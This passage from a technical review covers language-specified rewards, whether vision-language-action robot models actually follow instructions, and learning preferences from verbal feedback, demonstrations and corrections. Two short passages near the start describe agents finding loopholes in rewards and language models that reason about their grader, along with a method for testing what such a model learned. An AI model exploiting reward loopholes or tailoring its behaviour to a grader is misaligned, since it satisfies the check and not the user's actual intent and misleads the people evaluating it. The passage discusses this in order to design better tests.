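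So far, the evidence supports the review. The successes depended on a separate measure of success, on hints from researchers about the size of the reward, or on people watching the results. But Su and colleagues are right that words make rewards easier to correct. Users changed how one robot lay down and how another ran without having to edit the code.

### Testing a reward against its sentence

The quickest test requires no training. A tester writes pairs of situations that differ only in something the sentence mentions, and checks that the reward changes in the right direction. The tester also writes pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor, and checks that the reward stays the same. In Rescue World, two situations could have the same map, but the last delivery would be food in one and medicine in the other. Fetching food next should earn the bonus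 only if the last delivery was food. The faulty reward gives no bonus in either case, so the test would expose it within seconds.

A reward can pass this test and still have loopholes that an agent finds in training, so the tester also needs to train agents and have people judge them without knowing which reward each agent was trained on. Qian and colleagues did something close to this, but a stricter test would count every reward the model wrote, including those that crashed or spoiled the task, and would use new maps and several wordings of the same request.

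Some agents will happen to do what the user asked. In Rescue World, one of the five agents trained without any words kept to one type of supply as well as possible. Testers could rule out luck by changing a single word of the request. If the request is now to fetch a *different* type of supply after each delivery, newly trained agents should alternate between types.

The size of the reward needs its own test. In the yellow-tile example, the robot takes the detour if the penalties for the two tiles add up to more than the number of extra steps. The tester could show people detours of different lengths and ask which the robot should take. If they would accept up to 8 extra steps, the penalty should be about 4 per tile. People will disagree, and if half would accept up to 4 extra steps and the other half up to 20, the sentence is too vague to determine the penalty and the designer should ask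 the user.

If a language model can reason about its grader, testers also have to find out what the model learned from the reward. They could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, training one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards following the sentence and another to believe the opposite. If the model has learned to follow the sentence, both copies should behave the same way.

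## Whether trained robots act on the words they are given

Even if a reward perfectly matches the sentence it is meant to capture, a robot trained on that reward may learn to ignore the sentence. People who use language to give an agent goals, guidance or preferences assume that different words lead to different behaviour. Researchers have tested this assumption most closely on vision-language-action models, which control robots.

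Most of these models learn by imitation, not from rewards. People operate a robot by remote control, someone labels each recording with a sentence such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the network learns to predict the recorded movements from the images and the sentence. The best models succeed more than 90% of the time on standard tests, but these scores don't measure whether the robot's success depended at all on the words.

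### How a picture can replace an instruction

Suppose every recording that shows a cabinet has the label "open the cabinet", and every recording that shows a bottle has the label "pick up the bottle". The network can then predict the movements from the picture alone, so training gives it no reason to use the words. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this the vision shortcut and describe it with an inequality:

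I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. The left-hand side measures how much the movement depends on the instruction once the image is known. The right-hand side is how uncertain the instruction still is given the image, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). If each scene comes with a single task, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be too. If eight equally common tasks share a scene, the right-hand side is 3 bits, and the network can't predict the movements well without the words.

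To see how much this matters, the researchers trained one model in the usual way and another that never saw an instruction. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and the usual model in 47.8%. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in four groups:

| LIBERO group | With instructions | Without instructions |
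|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. In the Goal group, ten tasks share a scene, and 9.8% is about what a robot would score by picking one at random. The usual model scored 97.4%, which shows that the same kind of network learns to use words when the picture doesn't identify the task.

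### New instructions for old scenes

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, it picked up the soup, and when they took the bottle away, it tried to grasp empty air.

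A sensible instruction to do something else is a better test than nonsense, because a person given nonsense might also guess the task from seeing the bottle and the basket. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) left LIBERO's scenes unchanged and wrote 59 new tasks for them, checking in the simulator that each was physically possible. They tested π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones. When the new instruction named a different object to move, it succeeded 29.3% of the time. When the instruction named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, it failed all 260 attempts.

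Hou and Zhao then recorded demonstrations of some of the new tasks and trained the model further. Training on one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks raised success from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when the training also included LIBERO's 40 original tasks. Over all 59 new tasks, the better of two retrained models reached 22.8%, hardly more than before.

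### Choosing the right object and managing to move it

A robot may fail a new task even though it understood the instruction, for example because it dropped a bowl. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores intent (whether the robot goes for the right object, place or route) separately from execution. Its 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, which makes it hard for a robot to learn to guess the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. Guo, Xie and colleagues calculate that knowing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO.

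In one set of tasks, the robot has to pick out one of several similar objects by its position, such as the one to the left of another object. After training on these scenes, π0.5 had an intent score of 99.1%. The score fell to 16.0% when the instruction was blank, so the words clearly mattered. But when the researchers kept the instruction and swapped the objects around, the score also fell, to 45.5%, and the older π0's score fell from 98.2% to zero.

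New combinations of familiar words were also difficult for π0.5, whose intent score fell from 100% to 32.4% on tasks involving colours, sizes and shapes. But AGILE, which has the grammar built into its network, did as well on held-out instructions as on familiar ones.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the models use each instruction as a label for a memorised task. This would explain why a model can tell ten trained tasks apart by their instructions but fail when the same words appear in a new order. Better scene understanding didn't solve the problem. The vision-language part of the trained π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects in a scene. A newer model, Qwen3-VL, answered 19, but a robot policy built on it still had trouble with new instructions.

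### What to do and how to do it

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish what-level instructions, such as "Put the carrot on the plate", from how-level instructions, such as "Grasp the carrot by its green end". This is close to the distinction between goal words and guiding words. Most earlier tests covered only what-level instructions.

The researchers tested five models on simulated tasks in two settings. In the first, they collected failed attempts and had a language model watch a video of each one and write a short correction. Of the 50 corrections they checked, 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each attempt from the same starting point with no advice, with the correction, or with a reversed version of it, such as "left" for "right". In the second setting, a smaller model watched the robot work and either gave advice when it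 detected a failure or gave an instruction at every check.

| | Three general models | Two models built to follow instructions better |
|---|---|---|
| **Success when rerunning failed attempts** | | |
| No advice | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Reversed correction | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| **Success with advice during the task** | | |
| No advice | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| Advice after a detected failure | 68.2% | 61.5% |
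| Instruction at every check | 56.5% | 45.8% |

The reruns without advice had an advantage because they used a new random seed, while the corrected attempts kept the seed that had led to failure. Comparing the correction with its reverse is fairer, and the difference between those two wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models. In the second setting, some of the advice may have been wrong.

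Park and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the training data. A single sentence usually describes a whole recording, even though the robot reaches, grasps and carries during it, so the network never learns how different words should change a movement. To test this, they kept the same recordings and added about 273,000 sentences describing the movements in each segment. They then gave the retrained models corrections and their opposites and compared the robot's paths. The path after a correction went further in the stated direction than the path after its opposite in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models trained without the added sentences. Chance would give 50%.

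However, task success didn't consistently rise, perhaps because robots can often complete these tasks without the advice. The researchers therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a set of tasks that require information found only in the instructions. In one, a barrier that doesn't appear in the camera image blocks one side of a carrot, and the robot is told which side is open. Even after the extra training, robots completed this task only by passing over the barrier. In the other tasks, robots were told which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, and those that succeeded followed the instruction no more often than chance. The added sentences mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects.

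These were short tasks with one type of robot arm, but Guo and colleagues got a similar result. When they combined familiar waypoints and final orientations in new ways, none of their nine models completed more than 2% of the tasks.

A trained robot that people guide by talking must turn their words into movements immediately, which standard training data hardly teaches. LEARN's game-playing agent didn't need this ability, because the hints reached it only as rewards during training.

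### What people leave unsaid

People's instructions are also much less detailed than those in these robots' training data. In Xu and Wu (2026), *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, fifty people watched 15 demonstrations and wrote the instruction they would give another person. They used 9.1 words on average for tasks with one movement and 15.8 for tasks with three or more. They saved words by grouping things, as in "put all the yellow objects in the left bin". For the longer tasks, they mentioned only about a fifth as many separate steps as the tasks required.

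Xu and Wu classify instructions by three things: whether they state an action, an outcome or an intent; how they refer to objects; and whether they list each step. They then wrote different versions of the instructions for 120 simulated tasks and tested three models. With everything spelled out, π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time. Each of the following changes lowered its success:

| Change to the instruction | Example | Percentage points lost |
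|---|---|---|
| States the outcome instead of the action | "The banana should be in the bowl." | 4.5 |
| States only an intent or preference | "I want to clear the table." | 15.2 |
| Describes things instead of naming them | "Put the yellow fruit in the container." | 2.8 |
| Leaves out objects or destinations | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away." | 11.1 |
| Describes a whole set at once | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin." | 10.4 |

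The small loss for outcomes is good news for goal specification, since the robot could usually work out the action from the desired result. It had much more trouble working out the result from what the person wanted, though some of that loss may come from how success was scored. "I want to clear the table" doesn't mention a bowl, and a person might be just as happy if the robot put the banana somewhere else.

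When the instruction gave only an intent and named no objects or destinations, π0.5 still succeeded 18.8% of the time, half its best rate. The scene probably suggested the task, as it does with the vision shortcut.

Some failures occurred even when the instructions contained all the necessary information. Another model, π0-FAST, succeeded 8.2% of the time when it received fully specified steps all at once, and 19.5% when it received them one at a time. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 percentage points. A robot that seems not to understand a long instruction may instead be unable to carry out several steps from one prompt.

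### Evidence that words do affect movements

Other experiments show that language strongly affects what robots do. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a modified π0.5 on LIBERO's Goal tasks, where ten tasks share a scene. The model succeeded 75.59% of the time with reworded instructions. When its main language input received the instruction for a different task, success at the original task fell to 2.88%, which shows that the instruction determined which task the robot attempted.

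A smaller model, VLA-Adapter, succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original instructions but only 46.82% with reworded ones. Yet the movements it predicted from a reworded instruction were closest to those for the correct task in 67.5% of cases, where chance would be 10%. When the researchers gave the robot a reworded instruction but inserted the internal signal from the original wording just before the network's last stage, success rose from 60% to 96%. The model had often identified the right task, but small differences in the signal disrupted the part that generates movements.

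Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia. They changed an instruction, copied activity from a run with the original instruction back into the network one layer at a time, and measured how this affected the predicted movements. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly when a word such as "left" became "right". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. For GR00T, this had about the same effect as using a synonym. (In π0.5, a quick estimate and a more exact measurement disagreed on whether reversing a direction made the predictions better or worse, so the result is firmer for GR00T.)

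The robots' strong reaction to "left" is compatible with their failure to use corrections, because in these instructions the word usually identifies an object, as in "the left plate", and so specifies what to do rather than how to move. Wulff and Cangelosi also note that they compared every prediction with the original recording. Their results therefore show that the words influence the movements, but they don't show that the models interpret the words correctly.

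Newer models are also better at following instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to π0.5 whose training prompts describe how to do a task as well as what to do. A prompt can include the next step, the speed, a quality score, whether the robot is making a mistake, and a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The researchers tested the model on instructions that went against its training data. In one test, the robot had to clear a table by putting rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what robots did in the training recordings. In another, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed the opposite. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on both. A person could also talk it through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The studies by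 Guo, Park and their colleagues didn't test π0.7, so the low scores they report don't show the limits of current models.

### Training that makes the words matter

Lian and colleagues' remedy, also called LangForce, adds a training objective that compares how well the network can guess the instruction with and without information about the movement:

log P(instruction | image, movement) − log P(instruction | image)

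If the movement would suit any instruction equally well, the difference in log probability is zero. If the movement raises the probability of the right instruction from 25% to 50%, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69. Training rewards a large difference, which favors movements that fit the particular instruction. Success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real robot that had to pick up one of four vegetables, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

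The benefit of LangForce did not extend to new combinations of words in RoboFollow, where a model trained with it had an intent score of 18.6%, against 31.1% for a similar model trained without it. LangForce was also one of the two models in Park and colleagues' study meant to follow instructions better.

A more drastic approach is to hide the images for part of the training. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing why this might help. A model trained on instructions such as "lower the object" moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time when the image matched the instruction. When the image came from a recording of the opposite movement, the model did so only 35% of the time, so it usually followed the image instead of the instruction.

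The researchers then cut existing recordings into about 33,000 short segments, described each movement in words, and trained a model to predict the movement from only the description and the arm's position. Next, they trained the model on complete demonstrations with images, as usual. They tested it on a real robot that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. Each task began with the same scene, whichever target the instruction named.

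| Earlier training on the short segments | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| With images | 48.3% |
| Without images | 81.7% |
| Both | 83.3% |

The second and third rows use the same movements and descriptions, so the large difference between them must come from hiding the images. Each average covers only 60 attempts, but the comparison is the clearest evidence that removing the shortcut makes robots follow instructions better.

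Yin and Zhang used a separate language model to process the instruction without the image, and retrained the part of the network that generates movements. With these changes, VLA-Adapter's success rate on reworded instructions rose from 46.82% to 70.94%, although its training included no reworded instructions.

Designers can also strengthen the effect of the words after training. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a method that uses a second branch to do this while the robot is running. The method reduced failures in simulation and on real robots, but it can't supply a skill that the robot lacks. Guo and colleagues tried a related technique that exaggerates the difference between the movements predicted with and without the instruction. It lowered π0.5's intent score from 93.6% to 55.9% even on familiar tasks, probably because the prediction without an instruction is mostly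 a guess when many tasks share a scene.

### A test that a robot can't pass by looking

A convincing test would put the robot in a scene where it can already do two things, such as moving a cup to a shelf and moving it to a tray. The tester would change only the destination in the instruction and count the pair as correct only if the robot went to the right place both times. A robot that always does the same thing would score 0%, and one that chooses at random between the two would score 25%. The tester would also record where the robot tries to go as well as whether it gets there, so that a dropped cup doesn't count as a misunderstanding.

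The robot should have seen every word in training, but not the combination of words and scene used in the test. Testers should also reword each instruction without changing its meaning and check that the robot still goes to the same place. Otherwise, a robot could pass by reacting to any change in the text.

To test whether a robot follows guidance, each pair of instructions should keep the same goal and change only the route or grip. The invisible barrier is a good model, provided the robot has already shown that it can approach from either side when the recordings require it. To test preferences, the plate could go on a desk where the only space near the chair is next to the papers, and the two instructions could be "I don't want crumbs on my papers" and "I want my lunch within reach". Several places for the plate might satisfy each request, so people who know what the speaker asked for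 should judge the result, rather than a program that accepts only one position.

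## What words add to choices, demonstrations and corrections

If a person tells a robot "I don't want crumbs on my papers", the robot can learn why a plate should move, but not how far from the papers it should go. If the person moves the plate instead, the robot can measure the distance but has to guess the reason. Asking people for words as well as other evidence is worthwhile if the words add enough to justify the extra work.

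The most common alternative to words is a comparison. A person watches two videos of a robot, for example, and picks the better one. This is easy, but each choice gives at most one bit of information, so identifying the right one of the 390,625 possible lists of preference weights in FlightPref would take at least 19 choices. A comparison also leaves out the reason for the preference, as does choosing a flight from a menu.

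### Learning from praise and complaints

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied what an agent can learn when people give feedback in any form they like. In their game, one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. A second player, who could see the values, sent messages after each of ten rounds. The 104 pairs used praise or criticism, such as "Good job", in 63% of rounds and descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", in 34%. Only 6% of rounds included feedback on what the player should have done, such as "Top left would have been better".

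The researchers' program gives each message a sentiment score, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and works out which objects the message is about. "Good job" refers to whatever the robot has just collected, "top left" to the objects in that corner, and a description to the objects it names. The program then looks for values that explain the scores:

sentiment ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here f is the share of the message that concerns each kind of object, and w is the estimated value of that kind.

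Suppose the robot collects four pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher's praise scores 17. With the researchers' settings, the program estimates the value of pink squares at about 19 and yellow circles at about 5, since either could have earned the praise. These numbers aren't on the game's scale, but only their signs and relative sizes matter. If the teacher adds that yellow circles are bad, with a score of −16, the estimate for yellow circles falls to about −16. The estimate for pink squares rises to about 24, because the program now attributes all of the praise to them. A description can therefore correct what the program learned from earlier praise, even about objects the description doesn't mention.

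A second version of the program adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. It treats a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and after each message it lowers its estimates for everything the message didn't mention. The researchers also trained a small neural network on the recorded games to predict the values directly. They then had 148 new people teach one of the three artificial learners:

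| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Program without the extra rules | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Program with the extra rules | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the first experiment | 44.3 |

The human learners could also see their score after each round, so the best program came close to them with less information. In a separate test on recorded messages, the two extra rules helped most with descriptions, raising the score from 40.6 to 58.2.

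### Swapping what the user did not mention

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* applies a similar idea to comparisons. The user picks one of two options and says which features mattered. The system treats the other features as irrelevant, so it can swap their values between the two options and keep the user's choice as the answer to the new comparison.

In the paper's example, each mushroom has two features. The user prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and says that the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the important one. If the reward is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second, the choice by itself shows only that

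10w₁ + w₂ < 0

This is true if the user dislikes poison (w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0), but also if they don't care about poison and dislike the second feature (w₁ = 0, w₂ = −1). Swapping the second feature gives a new pair in which the user should prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1), so

10w₁ − w₂ < 0

The second explanation fails this condition. Adding the two conditions gives 20w₁ < 0, so the user must dislike the first feature.

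The number of new pairs grows quickly with the number of features. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the user mentions one, the system can swap any combination of the other five, which gives 31 new pairs. In tests with simulated users, the method learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons than a method that used only choices, especially when few features mattered. It also did better with real people's descriptions from FlightPref, after GPT-4 listed the features each description made relevant.

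People may still care about a feature they don't mention, though. Suppose a traveller picks a JetBlue flight for $200 over a Delta flight for $220 and explains, "I like JetBlue." They probably care about price, but the difference was too small to mention. The system would infer that they also prefer JetBlue at $220 to Delta at $200, which is plausible. If it ignored price entirely, it would also infer that they prefer JetBlue at $900. The method therefore swaps only the values that appear in the pair. Even this can produce a wrong preference if the feature the user mentions only just outweighs one they don't. The method also doesn't suit preferences that people can't break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size or bounce in general.

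The researchers measured the extra work with 36 people, who each gave one of three kinds of answer about 30 pairs of mushrooms. People who picked the better mushroom and also compared the two feature by feature took significantly longer than people who only picked. People who picked and also described the important features did not take significantly longer, but with only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

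### When a reason rules out a coincidence

A choice without a reason is especially misleading when two features always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every large box in the training videos is red and every small one is blue, colour predicts the person's choices as well as size does. A reward model trained on those choices may then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

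Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". One network represents the robot's movement as a list of numbers, and a language model represents the reason as another list, which defines a direction. ReCouPLe uses this direction to split the reward for a movement into two parts:

reward = part along the direction of the reason + everything else

Training rewards the network for using the first part to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two movements in the second part.

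The researchers tested this in simulation, with a large and a small cube on a table. In each training task, the large cube was always the same colour. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the movement with the large cube. These are the results for models that received camera images:

| Training | Picking up | Pushing | Placing | Pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
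| One task, choices only | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks, choices only | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks, with reasons used in a simpler way | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Four tasks, with ReCouPLe (strict version) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

A score far below 50% means the model had learned to rely on colour. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because the large cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. This variety is probably also necessary for the reasons to help. If large cubes were always red, the network could learn to connect the phrase "the cube is larger" with redness.

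A person doesn't have to explain every choice. In a version of the test without camera images, the researchers supplied reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. ReCouPLe was still right 78.3% of the time when picking up cubes with swapped colours, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. But a program supplied all the choices and reasons, so they were always correct. People may give a reason that sounds sensible but didn't affect their choice.

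### One remark instead of two videos

Words can also replace the comparison. In Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, a person watches one video of a robot and says how the robot's behavior should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

The system represents movements and remarks as lists of numbers, so that adding a remark's numbers to a movement's numbers gives the movement the person is asking for. From each remark, it infers that the person prefers the requested movement to the original, and probably also to the movements that other remarks would have produced. For example, someone who asks for more distance from the stove probably cares more about that than about speed. In simulation, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

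Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each gave 20 remarks in one session and made 20 comparisons in another. People rated the movements learned from remarks significantly higher during the session than those learned from comparisons, and average scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher for remarks. Each remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even with typing, because people watched one video instead of two. But eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found remarks convenient.

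These figures don't include the preparation. Before anyone could use the system, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 robot movements and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, to teach the system how words relate to movements. Learning from choices between videos doesn't require this step. Each remark must also name a single change, so a warning like "Be careful around that stove" would be too vague for the system.

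### Which parts of a demonstration matter

A demonstration contains much more information than a choice between two videos, but many reward functions can fit the same demonstration, as in all inverse reinforcement learning. For example, if a person guides a robot arm around a laptop and the arm also comes closer to them, they may want to protect the laptop or to have the arm nearby.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a sentence to narrow this down. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the positions and orientations that it needs to know. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which of these numbers are relevant. During training, the system changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

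penalty = sum over irrelevant numbers of |reward after the change − reward before the change|

A reward model would therefore be penalized for responding to the person's position, although that position fits the demonstration equally well. The researchers also tried deleting the numbers that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant, but this worked badly when GPT-4o made mistakes, because the reward model then lacked information it needed. With a penalty, the reward model can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

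In simulation, a reward model that received the sentence as an ordinary input, without the penalty, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL's accuracy. Masked IRL also worked with 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot. When the researchers used each model to choose among recorded movements, Masked IRL's choices fell short of the best available movement by 44.8% less than the other model's.

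A demonstration can also clarify the words. "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, so GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and looks for the object the person avoided. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. But this test covered only six preferences, each about a single object. A person who avoids two objects at once would be harder to interpret.

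### Speaking while steering

A physical correction has the same weakness as a demonstration. If a driver steers an automated car away from a traffic cone and towards a puddle, the car may learn that the driver likes puddles. *QuickLAP* combines the correction with what the driver says, using this rule for each feature:

change in weight = (σ²c + μ) / (λσ² + 1)

Here c is how much the correction changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that a language model estimates from the remark. The number σ² is large when this estimate is uncertain, and λ is large when the remark doesn't seem to concern the feature.

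Suppose the driver says "Stay away from the cones", so λ is 1 for cones. If the language model is confident (σ² = 0.1), the change is about 0.09c + 0.91μ, which mostly follows the words. For a vaguer remark (σ² = 9), the change is 0.9c + 0.1μ, which mostly follows the steering. For puddles, λ might be 100 and μ zero, so the change is at most 0.01c and the car learns almost nothing about them.

In a simulated task with a robot arm, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with corrections alone, 0.043 with words alone and 0.044 with both. These results are only limited evidence that the corrections were unnecessary, because the "words alone" version still gave the language model a description of each correction, and the simulated remarks were closely related to the features.

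The results were different when 15 people without special training taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their own words. Combining words and steering corrections led to significantly lower error than using either alone. People ranked the combined method first on average, though they didn't find it significantly easier than only steering. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any feature the car was learning about.

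Recording and processing a remark also took about 3 to 6 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 40 to 80 metres in that time, so the driver has to steer around the first cone, and the remark can only help with later ones.

### Words for what matters, demonstrations for how much

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that people should use words to say which features matter and demonstrations to show how much they matter. Its system, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each remark. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a bowl. The robot then learns each feature's weight from demonstrations.

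Twelve people corrected a simulated robot arm using FLEX and two simpler systems, one that only added features and one that only removed them from a long list. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they meant. But FLEX ignores any information about amounts in a remark. If someone asks the robot to stay *even further* from the laptop, the list of features is already right, so the remark has no effect. QuickLAP could use the remark to change the feature's weight. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for personal or surprising ones.

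### Preferences that are hard to put into words

All these methods assume that people can say what matters to them. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) argue that some preferences are too hard to describe or too numerous to list, but that a change in someone's behaviour can reveal them.

In one example, a person steers a robot straight over a shirt on the floor when throwing away a can, but takes it around a drill. The instruction is the same both times, so it can't explain the difference. The system gives GPT-4 descriptions of the two scenes, tells it that the person behaved differently, and asks which preferences could explain this and how likely each one is. If GPT-4 suggests that the person wants to avoid electronics, the robot also avoids a laptop, which wasn't in any of the demonstrations. If no explanation stands out, the system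 asks the person.

On nine simulated tasks, the method tended to do better than one that used only the instruction, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. In a 12-person study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food, asking for a description led to better results than relying on GPT-4's guess.

This is good evidence that people leave preferences unsaid, but weaker evidence that they can't say them. "Avoid electronics" is easy to say once someone thinks of it, and the system turns each preference into words before using it.

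*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example of a preference that is hard to describe. The researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to "jump like a real human". Most people can recognise a natural jump, but few could describe the timing and movement of each joint. Starting from that phrase, ICPL has GPT-4 write and revise reward code in rounds, as Eureka does, but uses a person's choices instead of a hand-written measure of success. In each round, the person picks the best and worst of six videos. Five rounds take 49 pairwise comparisons, including those needed to choose the overall winner.

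The resulting humanoid bent both legs and jumped steadily, and a clear majority of judges preferred it to one trained without this feedback. On nine other tasks, where a program made the choices, methods that learned from comparisons without a description needed more than 30 times as many comparisons to do as well. The description gave GPT-4 a good starting point, and the choices supplied details it left out.

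### The price of a reason

These results favour combining words with other evidence, but most don't show whether the words were worth the extra time. Studies often compare methods after the same number of answers, although an answer with a reason takes longer. If a choice between two videos takes 20 seconds and typing a reason takes another 10, a person can give 30 plain choices or 20 explained ones in ten minutes. Asking for reasons is then worthwhile only if the 20 explained choices lead to better predictions than the 30 plain ones.

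A fair experiment would give everyone the same amount of time and randomly assign them to make plain choices, explain every choice, explain a quarter of their choices, or comment on single videos. Other groups could give demonstrations or corrections, with or without words. Participants should use their own preferences, because in most of these studies the researchers assigned the preferences or had a program supply the reasons. The test should use situations where coincidences from training no longer hold, such as a large blue box next to a small red one. It should also count setup time, because a system that takes 40 hours to set up and saves each user 10 minutes needs 240 users to break even.

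The experiment could also measure how often the features people don't mention affect their choices. After someone explains a choice, the tester would swap the features they didn't mention and ask them to choose again. If 5% of people change their answer, not mentioning a feature is a good sign that it doesn't matter. If 30% do, about 30% of the training pairs made by swapping have the wrong answer, and it would be better to ask people which other features they care about.
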